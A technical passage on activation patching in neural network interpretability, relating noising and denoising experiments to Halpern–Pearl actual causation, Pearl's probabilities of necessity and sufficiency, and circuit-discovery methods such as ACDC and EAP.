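The best evidence concerns components that oppose the behaviour. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) denoised the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the Mary-and-John task. The three name movers had the highest recovery. Head 7 in layer 10 had strongly negative recovery, so restoring its clean output moved the network further from the right name. Restoring the early-layer residual stream at the position of the repeated name also had a large negative effect.

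*From Correlation to Cause* calls head 7 a backup head, but *Copy Suppression* (2023) classifies it as a negative head, which fits the negative recovery better. Head 7 and another negative head normally attend to the right name and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts with unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to both names, with average differences of 0.08 for head 7 and 0.0006 for the other. Their opposition to the right name therefore depends on the name movers' output.

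This makes head 7 a descendant of the two name movers in layer 9. For each one, AC2(b) includes a run that denoises it and freezes head 7 at head 7's clean output. That output reflects the signal from all the name movers, whereas in an ordinary denoising run head 7 would respond mainly to the restored one. Freezing head 7 would probably lower the logit difference, but neither study reports the result, and it cannot be inferred from single-head recovery scores.

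*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found opposing components in another task, counting the letters in a word. Inserting the clean outputs of some attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-3B reduced performance on average over 1,000 samples. A separate method, which reads the model's preferred answer at intermediate layers, indicated that heads in the final layer suppressed about 9% of the probability of the correct answer. Patching showed only traces of this suppression. An average over samples doesn't show whether restoring these heads would reverse a successful denoising run on any one prompt.

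*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "systematic false positives" in a different sense, for heads that denoising picks out even though they don't resolve conflicts. The study gave models worked examples, some of which contradicted others, and looked for the heads that resolve the contradiction. Denoising a head that only registers the contradiction also restores the right answer, because no contradiction is left to resolve. Such a head may still be a cause of the right answer in the clean run. If inserting its conflict signal into that run makes the answer wrong, the head's clean value is a but-for cause.

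Dormant pathways resemble Billy's throw more closely. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. It has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if they sum to more than 0. Unit 3 is 0 on every natural input. When the researchers shift a class-B activation by the average difference between the classes, the hidden units become (0, 0, 0.5) for one of the two class-B inputs, so the network outputs "A" entirely because of unit 3. Freezing that unit at 0 would restore the output "B", just as freezing BH saves the bottle.

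The shifted activation is not a value from any class-A run, so this is not a denoising run and AC2(b) doesn't apply. But copying real values can also create unnatural states. Grant and colleagues prove that copying only some coordinates of an activation will almost always produce a combination outside the natural range, given enough patches. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, taking one coordinate from (r, 0) and the other from (0, r) can give (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre.

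Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a dormant pathway in GPT-2 small. Patching a single direction in the activations of one MLP layer, between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names, lowered the logit difference by 46.7% on average. Patching the whole layer, which copies that direction and all the others, raised it by 8%. Copying more from the same source run removed the effect, as happens when an AC2(b) run fails. But the patch was meant to produce the wrong name, and GPT-2 small usually gives the right name on both prompts. The wrong name was not the answer in the source run, so under AC1 nothing in that run can be a cause of it. The single-direction patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases.

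Their toy version does allow a denoising test. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is the third value plus twice the second. Let x be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let φ be the statement that the output is above 0.5. The researcher patches along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two hidden values.

- Denoising gives (½, ½, 0) and an output of 1, so φ returns.
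- Resetting the second hidden value to its clean value of 0 gives an output of 0, so φ fails and the witness with it.
- Noising along the same direction gives (½, −½, 1) and an output of 0, so φ fails in the clean run.

The last result makes the patched direction a but-for cause if the model has a variable for it. Makelov and colleagues call the direction illusory because the second hidden value never varies on natural inputs, but they concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because with different axes for the hidden layer, the same direction would be the one that carries the signal.

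## Which direction tests necessity and which tests sufficiency?

In the usual answer, which comes from Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether that value is sufficient to restore it. They add that neither result implies the other.

Later work often uses the same labels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite Heimersheim and Nanda as advocates of testing for both necessity and sufficiency. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds the labels into a software library for reward models, networks that score a language model's responses. Its noising mode "measures necessity" and its denoising mode "measures sufficiency". *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* uses ablation to find the parts a task needs, and denoising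 to test whether restoring one part is enough to bring back the answer.

At least one source disagrees. Mechanistic Validity's undated guide, *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, scores each component by its normalised recovery under denoising, but classifies a high score as "necessity-oriented" evidence that does not establish sufficiency. This label is misleading about the clean run, because denoising A scores 1 in the OR gate, where the answer survives without A, and 0 in the AND gate, where the answer needs A.

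Halpern calls clause AC2(a) of the original definition a necessity condition and AC2(b) a sufficiency condition. The usual patching labels fit these clauses only loosely, because a successful noising run satisfies AC2(a) in full, while a successful denoising run verifies only one of the many instances of AC2(b).

### Exchanging the two runs

So far, the clean run has been the one to explain. But the corrupted run has an output too, and someone might ask why the network preferred "Paris" there. The effect is then ¬φ, the candidate cause is X = x_corr, and the context is u_corr. The but-for test for this new question works out as follows:

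1. In u_corr, X = x_corr and ¬φ are both true, so AC1 holds.
2. X = x_corr is a but-for cause of ¬φ if some other value of X makes ¬φ false. That is the same as making φ true.
3. Take x_clean as the other value. The test is then whether [X←x_clean]φ is true in u_corr.
4. This is the formula for denoising.

If denoising a single component restores φ, its corrupted value is a but-for cause of ¬φ in the corrupted run. By Proposition 2.2, it is then a cause under all three definitions. By the same exchange, noising tests whether the corrupted value is enough to produce ¬φ in an otherwise clean run.

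| Experiment | Question about φ | Question about ¬φ |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | Did the clean run need x_clean for φ? | Is x_corr enough to produce ¬φ in the clean run? |
| Denoising | Is x_clean enough to produce φ in the corrupted run? | Did the corrupted run need x_corr for ¬φ? |

The labels "necessary" and "sufficient" therefore depend on which run we are explaining, and so does whether a gate acts as an AND or an OR. In the corrupted run of an AND gate, both inputs are 0 and either one alone would keep the output at 0, so the failure is overdetermined. Denoising therefore misses the inputs of an AND gate for the same reason that noising misses the inputs of an OR gate.

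The exchange also explains the earlier false positives. In the run where nobody throws, Billy's not throwing is a but-for cause of the bottle staying whole. In the loader's corrupted run, the empty gun is a but-for cause of the prisoner's survival. Both verdicts are correct for those runs, and the error comes from applying them to the clean run, where a different rock broke the bottle and a different gun killed the prisoner.

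The choice of clean run is sometimes arbitrary. Nadaf's library compares a preferred response with a dispreferred one, and a researcher could ask either why the first scored high or why the second scored low. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, small networks must infer from labelled strings whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a new string. The clean and corrupted prompts contain the same strings, but their labels follow opposite rules. A patched run that denoises the copy-first task therefore also noises the copy-last task.

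This double reading matters for one of the study's results. In networks that learned one task before the other, replacing the second layer's attention output with an average left copy-last accuracy at 99.1%, so the study concluded that copy-last doesn't need this attention block. But the main way to restore the copy-first answer was to patch the input to the same block's keys, which help determine where it attends. Whenever that patch restored the first symbol, it replaced the last symbol as the answer, so the copy-last run did need its own key input rather than the other run's.

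The two results are compatible because they use different alternative values. The attention block mainly supports the first symbol. An average output probably gives that symbol too little support to win, but keys from a copy-first run can make the block favour the first symbol.

Also, ¬φ need not be a specific wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the network, because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer to begin with. Suppose the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, and a damaging patch gives the two answers equal logits. The normalised recovery is then 0.5, although the patch supplied no information about the right answer. This recovery shows only that the wrong answer's lead depended on something the patch disrupted.

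### Pearl's two probabilities

The distinction between necessary and sufficient causes is much older than patching. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, a 1999 article in the journal *Synthese*, traces it to John Stuart Mill and gives each notion a formula. Let X have two values, x and x′. In the notation used here, the *probability of necessity* is

PN = P([X←x′]¬φ | X = x and φ).

It is the probability that φ would have been absent without x, given that x and φ both occurred. The *probability of sufficiency* is

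PS = P([X←x]φ | X = x′ and ¬φ).

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that x would have produced φ, given that both were absent. Pearl conditions on their absence because producing something means taking it from absent to present.

These formulas can be applied to patching over a collection of prompt pairs, with x meaning "the component has its clean value" and x′ meaning "the component has its corrupted value". PN is then the fraction of clean runs in which noising removes φ, and PS is the fraction of corrupted runs in which denoising restores it. The usual labels agree with Pearl's definitions, as long as "sufficient" means sufficient in the corrupted runs the researcher tried.

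Exchanging x with x′ and φ with ¬φ turns each formula into the other. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses this symmetry to derive bounds on PS from bounds on PN.

Pearl also proves that each quantity ignores one kind of addition to the model:

- PN does not change if we add an independent factor that can block the effect. PN considers only cases where the effect occurred, so nothing blocked it in those cases.
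- PS does not change if we add an independent alternative cause. PS considers only cases where the effect was absent, so the alternative cause was inactive.

Noising still finds the inputs of the AND gate because that gate adds a possible blocker, and denoising still finds the inputs of the OR gate because that gate adds an alternative cause.

Pearl defines a third quantity, PNS, as the probability that φ would be present with x and absent with x′. It satisfies

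PNS = P(x, φ) · PN + P(x′, ¬φ) · PS.

In a collection of prompt pairs, half the runs are clean and half are corrupted, so PNS is the average of the noising and denoising success rates. It is 0.5 for an input to either an AND gate, (1 + 0)/2, or an OR gate, (0 + 1)/2, so a study that averaged the two scores could not distinguish the gates.

Epidemiologists cannot compute these quantities by counting, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without an exposure. Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2000) derives the tightest possible bounds from experimental and observational data. It also shows that the data determine all three exactly if the exposure never prevents the effect. A researcher studying a neural network does not need that assumption, because they can rerun the same prompt with the other value.

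*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates the probability of sufficiency (PS) with an AND gate. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, so each has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1. But the PS of the match is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1, while the PS of oxygen is roughly the probability that someone strikes a match, which is close to 0. The gate is symmetric in its inputs, so the difference comes entirely from how common each input is.

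In one variation, match and oxygen are both present half the time and both absent otherwise. Whenever there is no fire, both are missing, so supplying only one doesn't start a fire and both PS values are 0. A prompt pair that corrupts both inputs of an AND gate has the same structure.

If match and oxygen instead vary independently, Pearl gets 1/3 for each. He conditions only on the absence of fire, which gives the *probability of enablement* from the 1999 article. The definition of PS also requires conditioning on the absence of the match, which gives 1/2 because oxygen is then present half the time.

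PN and PS are *counterfactual* because they concern what would have happened in a case whose outcome we already know. Joshi and colleagues warn that such claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But if the network is deterministic, we can find out what would have happened for a fixed prompt and a fixed inserted value by rerunning it.

An average over many cases may not show whether a cause was necessary in each case. Pearl gives the example of guessing a fair coin toss. Always guessing heads has no effect on the average chance of winning, but every winner would have lost by guessing the other side.

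### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how much PS depends on the corrupted prompts. Let N and P be 1 when the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace" have their clean values. H = N represents the head that copies "Nobel", U = min(H, P) represents the neuron that activates only when both words are present, and φ is U = 1.

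Heimersheim and Nanda corrupt both words, but also suggest replacing one at a time. The equations give these results for single patches:

| Words replaced in the corrupted prompt | Noising removes φ | Denoising restores φ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | N, P, H, U | U |
| "Nobel" only | N, H, U | N, H, U |
| "Peace" only | P, U | P, U |

When both words are replaced, noising finds the whole circuit, but denoising finds only its last component, because that component's clean value already reflects both words. The final state of the residual stream at the answer position is an extreme case, since denoising it restores the clean output in any transformer, on any task.

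Replacing only "Nobel" makes the head sufficient too, because the neuron still receives "Peace" from the corrupted prompt. Noising no longer detects P, because P has the same value in both runs. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's advice that a narrower change between the prompts makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

The head corresponds to the match, and "Peace" corresponds to oxygen. Among pairs that replace "Nobel", the head's PN is always 1. If 30% of these pairs leave "Peace" in place, the head's PS is 0.3. Anyone who claims that the head "is sufficient" therefore has to specify the corrupted prompts.

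Heimersheim and Nanda also patch connections instead of whole components. Denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore the answer. Preserving the answer while noising everything else requires leaving those two connections clean, as well as the one from the head to the neuron. They conclude that successful denoising identifies a *cross-section* of the circuit, whereas successful noising identifies parts of it. The first conclusion needs qualifying when a circuit has redundant parts. Denoising A in an OR gate restores the answer, but A is not a full cross-section, since B provides a second route.

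The word "sufficiency" also has another use in this field. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, sets every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checks whether the rest still produces the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a similar check that inserts corrupted values instead of zeros. If R is everything outside the circuit, their check asks whether

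[R←r_corr]φ

is true in u_clean. This overwrites components of the clean run, as noising does, but it counts the *survival* of φ as success. The components inside the circuit must compute their own values from whatever still reaches them. In the Nobel circuit, the neuron alone fails this test because the noised head no longer supplies "Nobel", although denoising the neuron restores the answer. So the direction of patching doesn't by itself determine whether an experiment tests sufficiency.

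### Sufficiency in every context

Denoising tests whether x_clean produces φ in one context, u_corr. The same test in the clean run would be pointless, because [X←x_clean]φ is true in u_clean for every component, relevant or not. A stronger notion of sufficiency requires x_clean to produce φ in *all* contexts.

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers distinguishes three notions of this kind:

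- X = x is *weakly sufficient* for φ if setting X to x makes φ true in every context, with nothing else overwritten.
- X = x is *directly sufficient* if φ is true in every context even when someone sets all the other variables, apart from the outcome, to arbitrary values.
- X = x is *strongly sufficient* if it fixes the values of a set of variables that includes the outcome, in every context and whatever values the variables outside that set take.

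Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency. In a chain where A copies X and Y copies A, X = 1 is not directly sufficient for Y = 1, because someone could set A to 0. X = 1 is strongly sufficient, because it fixes A and Y together.

According to Beckers, the conditions for a *sufficient cause* in Halpern's 2016 book include weak sufficiency and actual causation. Billy's throw is weakly sufficient because the bottle shatters whenever he throws, whether or not Suzy does. But it is not an actual cause of the shattering when Suzy's rock arrives first.

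Applied to the earlier examples, with contexts that can give the inputs any combination of values, the definitions yield these results:

| Component | Denoising restores φ? | Weakly sufficient? | Strongly sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate, either input | no | no | no |
| OR gate, either input | yes | yes | yes |
| Suzy's throw | yes | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw | yes | yes | no |
| Loader, A | yes | no | no |
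| Lamp, switch A | yes | no | no |

Trying more contexts would show that loading B's gun and moving the lamp's switch A to 1 do not always produce their effects. If neither B nor C shoots, loading B's gun kills nobody. If the lamp's other switches are at 0 and −1, moving A to 1 leaves the lamp off. Billy's throw would still pass the test, because it shatters the bottle in every context.

Strong sufficiency distinguishes the two throws. Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits and the bottle shatters, whatever Billy does and whatever value we assign to his hit. Billy's throw does not guarantee any such sequence of events leading to the shattering, because whether his rock hits an intact bottle depends on whether Suzy throws.

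For the five components that denoising finds, strong sufficiency agrees with the modified definition if parts of causes count as causes. It doesn't agree for the AND gate, where each input is a cause but isn't sufficient without the other. Strong sufficiency would also be very hard to establish in a real network, because it has to hold in every context, which here means every prompt the network could receive. No realistic number of successful runs can prove that, though a single failure can refute it.

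Beckers doubts that AC2(b) expresses sufficiency. AC2(b) allows a witness to hold W at values that never occurred, so the supposedly sufficient events may not all have happened. A denoising witness has this problem because it combines x_clean with w_corr.

Beckers starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and combines different notions of sufficiency and necessity into twelve definitions. One of them is equivalent to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and clean freezing shows how the two ideas can meet:

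1. Take X = x_clean together with W = w_clean. In the clean run, these values are sufficient for φ, because setting variables to their actual values changes nothing.
2. X = x_clean is a necessary element of that set if replacing it with x_corr, while keeping W = w_clean, makes the set insufficient.
3. That happens exactly when [X←x_corr, W←w_clean]¬φ is true in u_clean, which is AC2(aᵐ).

Noising with clean freezing therefore tests necessity *within a set* that is sufficient in the clean run. Calling it simply a necessity test can mislead, because φ might persist without X if nothing were frozen.

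### How far the two effects differ

When the output is a number, noising and denoising each produce an effect of some size, and the difference between them has a simple form. Let f(rest, X) be the output, where c means clean and k means corrupted. "Rest" is the prompt and everything else that X cannot influence, while the descendants of X recompute. The four possible runs are then:

- f(c,c), the clean run
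- f(c,k), the clean run with X noised
- f(k,c), the corrupted run with X denoised
- f(k,k), the corrupted run

The noising effect is the drop f(c,c) − f(c,k), and the denoising effect is the rise f(k,c) − f(k,k). Subtracting the second from the first gives

**f(c,c) − f(c,k) − f(k,c) + f(k,k).**

Statisticians call this an interaction: it measures how much the effect of X depends on the state of the rest. For an input to each type of gate, where the adder's inputs contribute 1 each, the values are:

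| Gate | f(c,c) | f(c,k) | f(k,c) | f(k,k) | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Adder | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A positive difference means X matters more when the rest is clean, as when two components depend on each other. A negative difference means it matters less, as when another component can do the same job. If the difference is zero, both directions give the same score.

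*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines the effect of a patch as the patched output measure minus the unpatched one. This formula covers both noising and denoising, so the score alone doesn't show which run the researcher started from. Computing the interaction requires both patched runs.

Mediation analysis makes the same distinction under different names. The exposure is the change from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and X is the mediator. The *pure indirect effect* is the effect of changing X from its corrupted to its clean value while the prompt stays corrupted, so it equals the denoising effect. The *total indirect effect* is the effect of the same change in X when the prompt is clean, so it equals the noising effect. The interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect.

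The rest of the prompt's influence is the direct effect, and there are two matching ways to split the whole:

f(c,c) − f(k,k) = [f(c,c) − f(c,k)] + [f(c,k) − f(k,k)]

f(c,c) − f(k,k) = [f(k,c) − f(k,k)] + [f(c,c) − f(k,c)]

The first line uses the noising effect as the indirect part, and the second uses the denoising effect. For an input to the OR gate, the first split gives 0 + 1, so none of the influence passes through A, while the second gives 1 + 0, so all of it does. Both splits correctly describe the same four runs. If we treat the clean prompt as the starting level instead, the names "pure" and "total" swap, as do "necessary" and "sufficient".

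The comparison works only if both directions use the same two values of X. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* instead compares patching with removing a component's contribution. In its simplified network, the patching effect depends on how much the component differs between the two prompts, whereas the ablation effect depends on its value on the receiving prompt, so neither effect bounds the other. Suppose a component contributes 5 on the donor prompt and 4 on the receiving prompt, and contributions add up. Patching changes the output by 1 and ablation changes it by 4, even though there is no interaction.

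The scale of the output matters too. Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one, so their interaction in logits is zero. Now measure the probability of the right answer, with only two answers possible:

- If the corrupted logit difference is −3, restoring neither, one or both components gives probabilities of about 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73. The interaction is 0.73 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.05 = +0.24, so the pair resembles an AND gate.
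- If the corrupted logit difference is −1, the probabilities are about 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. The interaction is 0.95 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.27 = −0.24, so the pair resembles an OR gate.

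## How have witnesses been searched for in neural networks, and what was found?

In the experiments that froze backup heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia, researchers tried a few sets W that they had picked in advance. An automatic search can try many more, but it needs a rule for deciding which components to change, freeze or leave alone. Methods for finding circuits already include such rules, although they are designed to describe how a network performs a task rather than to find the causes of one output.

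### Circuits found from both directions

Mueller recommends patching in both directions, and Chen and colleagues did so while searching for whole circuits in GPT-2 small. They patched *edges*, the connections through which one component receives another's output. Overwriting an edge changes what one receiver gets from the sender, while the sender's other receivers still get its ordinary output. In a causal model, each edge is therefore a separate variable that copies its sender's value.

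They used three tasks. One was the Mary-and-John task. In the second, the model continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and the corrupted prompt starts the war in 1501. In the third, the model continues "Many girls insulted" with "themselves", and the corrupted prompt has "girl". On each task they ran three search methods:

- **ACDC** is a greedy search. Starting from the output and working backwards, it overwrites one edge at a time and leaves the edge overwritten unless the output changes by more than a threshold.
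- **EAP** uses gradients to estimate what overwriting each edge would do if all other edges kept their ordinary values. It keeps the edges with the largest estimates.
- **EdgePruning** learns a weight for every edge at once, looking for a small set of edges that preserves the output.

All three methods normally use noising. Chen and colleagues added a denoising version of each, and a combined version that uses both criteria. To measure changes in the output they used KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another. They then sorted the edges by comparing the noising circuit with the denoising circuit:

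| In the noising circuit? | In the denoising circuit? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | AND |
| no | yes | OR |
| yes | yes | ADDER |

To check the labels on the Mary-and-John task, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. With AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if losing any input disables the gate. With ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage. Removing a single OR edge had little effect.

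The OR result is weak evidence by itself. An edge gets the OR label partly because noising didn't select it, so the sorting alone would produce a small effect, and an irrelevant edge would behave the same way. The distinctive sign of an OR gate is damage when its last remaining input is removed. Removing two edges reveals this only if the gate has exactly two inputs.

### Completeness, faithfulness and random seeds

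Chen and colleagues compared the circuits at equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, by two standards. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is overwritten. It is *complete* if the rest of the model can no longer do the task when the circuit is removed.

Removing a combined circuit harmed performance more than removing a noising circuit. This fits the gate analysis, because a noising search leaves some inputs of each OR gate outside the circuit, where they can still support the answer. The gap was largest for EAP, which misses every input of an OR gate in the noising direction because it estimates each input's effect while the others are still active.

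The combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful on average, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. EAP was again an exception, with noising circuits clearly less faithful than combined ones. A faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, but EAP finds none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the similar faithfulness scores make it hard to show the advantage of their combined circuits.

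They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, pairs of noising circuits disagreed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits. The average difference was 127 edges for ACDC, 14.5 for EAP and 509.5 for EdgePruning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OR gates, because a noising search keeps an arbitrary input to each gate. The choice of input depends on the search order in ACDC and on the initial weights in EdgePruning. But the combined version of EdgePruning averages two separately learned sets of weights. Averaging itself reduces random variation, so OR gates may not account for the whole difference.

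In the circuits that ACDC found on the Mary-and-John task, AND gates usually join heads with different functions. For example, a name mover needs input both from the heads that steer it away from the repeated name and from induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one steering head. The three name movers feed the final output through an ADDER gate.

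### Which edges get the wrong label

Comparing two circuits works only if both searches are equally selective. Suppose an ADDER edge ranks 80th in both directions. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit has 60, the edge appears only in the noising circuit and gets the label AND. If the sizes are swapped, it gets the label OR. Chen and colleagues tested this by holding a noising circuit at 100 edges and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Mislabelling was acceptably low when the sizes were about equal, so they matched the sizes in their other experiments.

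When the two circuits are matched in size, with n edges each and s shared, n − s edges get the label AND and n − s get the label OR, whatever the network is like. The number of OR edges is therefore a poor measure of how much redundancy a network contains. That number also depends on the method. ACDC found similar numbers of all three types, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges.

A greedy search causes another problem, which follows from Chen and colleagues' own account of how ACDC treats a gate with two inputs, A₁ and A₂. Suppose it tests A₁ first:

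| Method and gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Resulting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, OR gate | A₂ | A₁ and A₂ | A₁ is OR, A₂ is ADDER |
| ACDC, AND gate | A₁ and A₂ | A₂ | A₁ is AND, A₂ is ADDER |
| EAP, OR gate | neither | A₁ and A₂ | both are OR |
| EAP, AND gate | A₁ and A₂ | neither | both are AND |

ACDC gives the two inputs of each gate different labels, although they play identical roles. EAP labels them correctly because it finds either both inputs or neither in each direction.

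### Does an "OR" edge meet a Halpern–Pearl clause?

In the best case, denoising an OR edge restores φ on a particular prompt, and noising it leaves φ true. With the rest of the network at corrupted values, AC2(a) then holds, as it does for every edge, and one instance of AC2(b) holds too. Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the loader all show this pattern, so the OR label doesn't determine whether an edge is an actual cause under any of the three definitions.

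An edge labelled OR in the experiment may fail even the one instance of AC2(b) that a successful denoising run would have established. Chen and colleagues' denoising criterion selects edges that move the output away from the corrupted output, but this need not restore the right answer.

The noising half of ACDC comes closer to a Halpern–Pearl test, because it leaves discarded edges at their corrupted values while it tests the next edge. Let R be the set of edges discarded so far and e the next edge, and suppose that φ is still true until ACDC overwrites e:

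1. Overwriting R and e together makes φ false on the clean prompt. AC2(a) therefore holds for e, with R frozen at corrupted values.
2. ACDC works backwards from the output, so it has not yet changed anything that e's sender reads. Before the overwrite, e has its clean value and φ is true. This is the first instance of AC2(b).
3. Jointly noising R and e removes φ, so together they contain a cause under the modified definition.
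4. If the model is monotone, that cause must include e. Otherwise, overwriting R alone would already have removed φ. So e is part of a cause under the modified definition and, by Theorem 2.3, a cause under the other two.

In the OR gate, ACDC discards A₁ and then finds that A₂ matters. Removing A₁ is the same kind of witness that made the lightning a cause of the forest fire. The final circuit contains A₂ but not A₁, although A₁ is just as much a cause. To test for actual causation, a researcher would have to record the discarded edges and check φ on each prompt, instead of applying a threshold to the change in KL divergence as ACDC does.

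### The cost of an exact answer

Computer scientists group problems into classes according to how hard they are in the worst case. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in it. The results for the Halpern–Pearl definitions involve these classes:

- **NP**: if the answer is yes, there is a proof of it that a computer can check quickly.
- **co-NP**: if the answer is no, there is a proof of it that a computer can check quickly.
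- **Σ₂ᴾ**: a yes requires one choice that works against every possible challenge.
- **Π₂ᴾ**: a yes requires every possible challenge to have an answer.
- **D₁ᴾ**: an NP question and a co-NP question must both have the answer yes.
- **D₂ᴾ**: a Σ₂ᴾ question and a Π₂ᴾ question must both have the answer yes.

Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues proved the complexity results for the updated definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014). Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz had earlier determined the complexity for the original definition, and Halpern did so for the modified definition in 2015.

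| Definition | Deciding whether a set is a cause | Deciding whether a single variable is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete (every cause is a single variable) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete if all variables are binary |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if all variables are binary |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |

The definitions differ in complexity because their clauses differ. Under the original definition, there must be a witness for which φ stays true in every run of the sufficiency clause, which has the form of a Σ₂ᴾ question. The updated definition also allows causes that are sets, so AC3 adds a Π₂ᴾ question about whether any smaller set would do. The modified definition has no sufficiency clause, so a proposed witness can be checked with one run, and AC2 is in NP. Finding one witness for a smaller set refutes minimality, so AC3 is in co-NP.

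Even for single variables under the modified definition, choosing what to freeze is hard. Halpern proves this by turning any logical formula into a causal model. Take the formula "P and not Q". Let P and Q copy a variable X, and let Y be 1 only if X is 1 and the formula is true. In the actual situation, every variable is 0. Setting X to 1 also sets P and Q to 1, so the formula is false and Y stays 0. But if Q is frozen at 0, setting X to 1 makes Y 1, so X = 0 is a cause of Y = 0. For a longer formula, finding a set to freeze means finding values that make the formula true, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

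### All the causes of one prediction

These results concern the worst case, and exact searches can still succeed on small models. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* presents an algorithm that finds every cause of a network's prediction under the modified definition. The variables are the network's input features, not its internal components. Each feature is true or false, and structural equations define how some features depend on others.

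In the paper's example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or above counts as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure. Changing the expenses alone lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause. Removing the negative cashflow alone doesn't lower the score enough, because in this applicant's case the equations then switch unsecured exposure on. If unsecured exposure is frozen at its actual value, removing the negative cashflow does bring the score below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause. Unsecured exposure plays the same role here as Billy's hit.

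The algorithm avoids testing every frozen set separately:

1. It takes candidate sets in order of size and skips any that contain a cause it has already found. This enforces AC3.
2. It flips the candidate's features. Every other feature can either follow its equation or stay frozen at its actual value, and at first the algorithm leaves all these choices open.
3. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for the network's output that hold however the open choices turn out.
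4. If φ is true everywhere between the limits, it discards all these choices at once. If φ is false everywhere, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two by settling the choice for one feature, and returns to step 3 for each half.

With n features, there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, because each feature is flipped, frozen or free to respond. For 28 features, that is about 2.3 × 10¹³. On randomly generated causal models, every run with up to 28 features finished within the 180-second limit, and the median time at 28 was 34.5 seconds. A third of runs timed out at 30 features, and all did at 34. Exhaustive search finished every run only up to 20 features.

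Running time depended much less on the size of the network. With 10 features, it barely changed when the network grew from 96 to 8,160 hidden units. The main obstacle to using such a method on circuits is therefore the number of causal variables. If the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small were the variables, there would be about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

Only 52 of the 10,885 causes found were single features, so testing one variable at a time would have missed almost all of them. About 41% contained more than eight features. Nearly all the causes came from the 34 runs, out of 115, that found 15 or more each. The models were random, so trained circuits may look different.

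### Are the "spurious" causes spurious?

The same study examined a network that flags households in the US food-assistance programme SNAP for review. The network takes 20 features, ten of which follow from the other ten under the programme's rules. For the 11 distinct household profiles that the network flagged, the median number of causes was 23. Treating all 20 features as independent raised the median to 50. The study classified 14.9% of the causes found this way as spurious, because changing the features in them no longer reversed the decision once the dependent features responded. On the random models, the corresponding share was 5.0%.

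This use of "spurious" is stricter than the modified definition:

1. In the independent version, flipping a set of features leaves all the others at their actual values.
2. In the version with dependencies, freezing all the other features at their actual values gives the network exactly the same input, so the decision is reversed there too.
3. The modified definition allows this freeze, so the set satisfies AC2(aᵐ). It may be larger than necessary, but it contains a cause.

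The 14.9% of sets therefore fail when nothing is frozen, but they do not fail AC2(aᵐ). They can still be poor explanations in practice, because the frozen state may describe a household that the programme's rules make impossible. Freezing components in combinations that no prompt produces raises the same concern.

### Circuits and blocking sets

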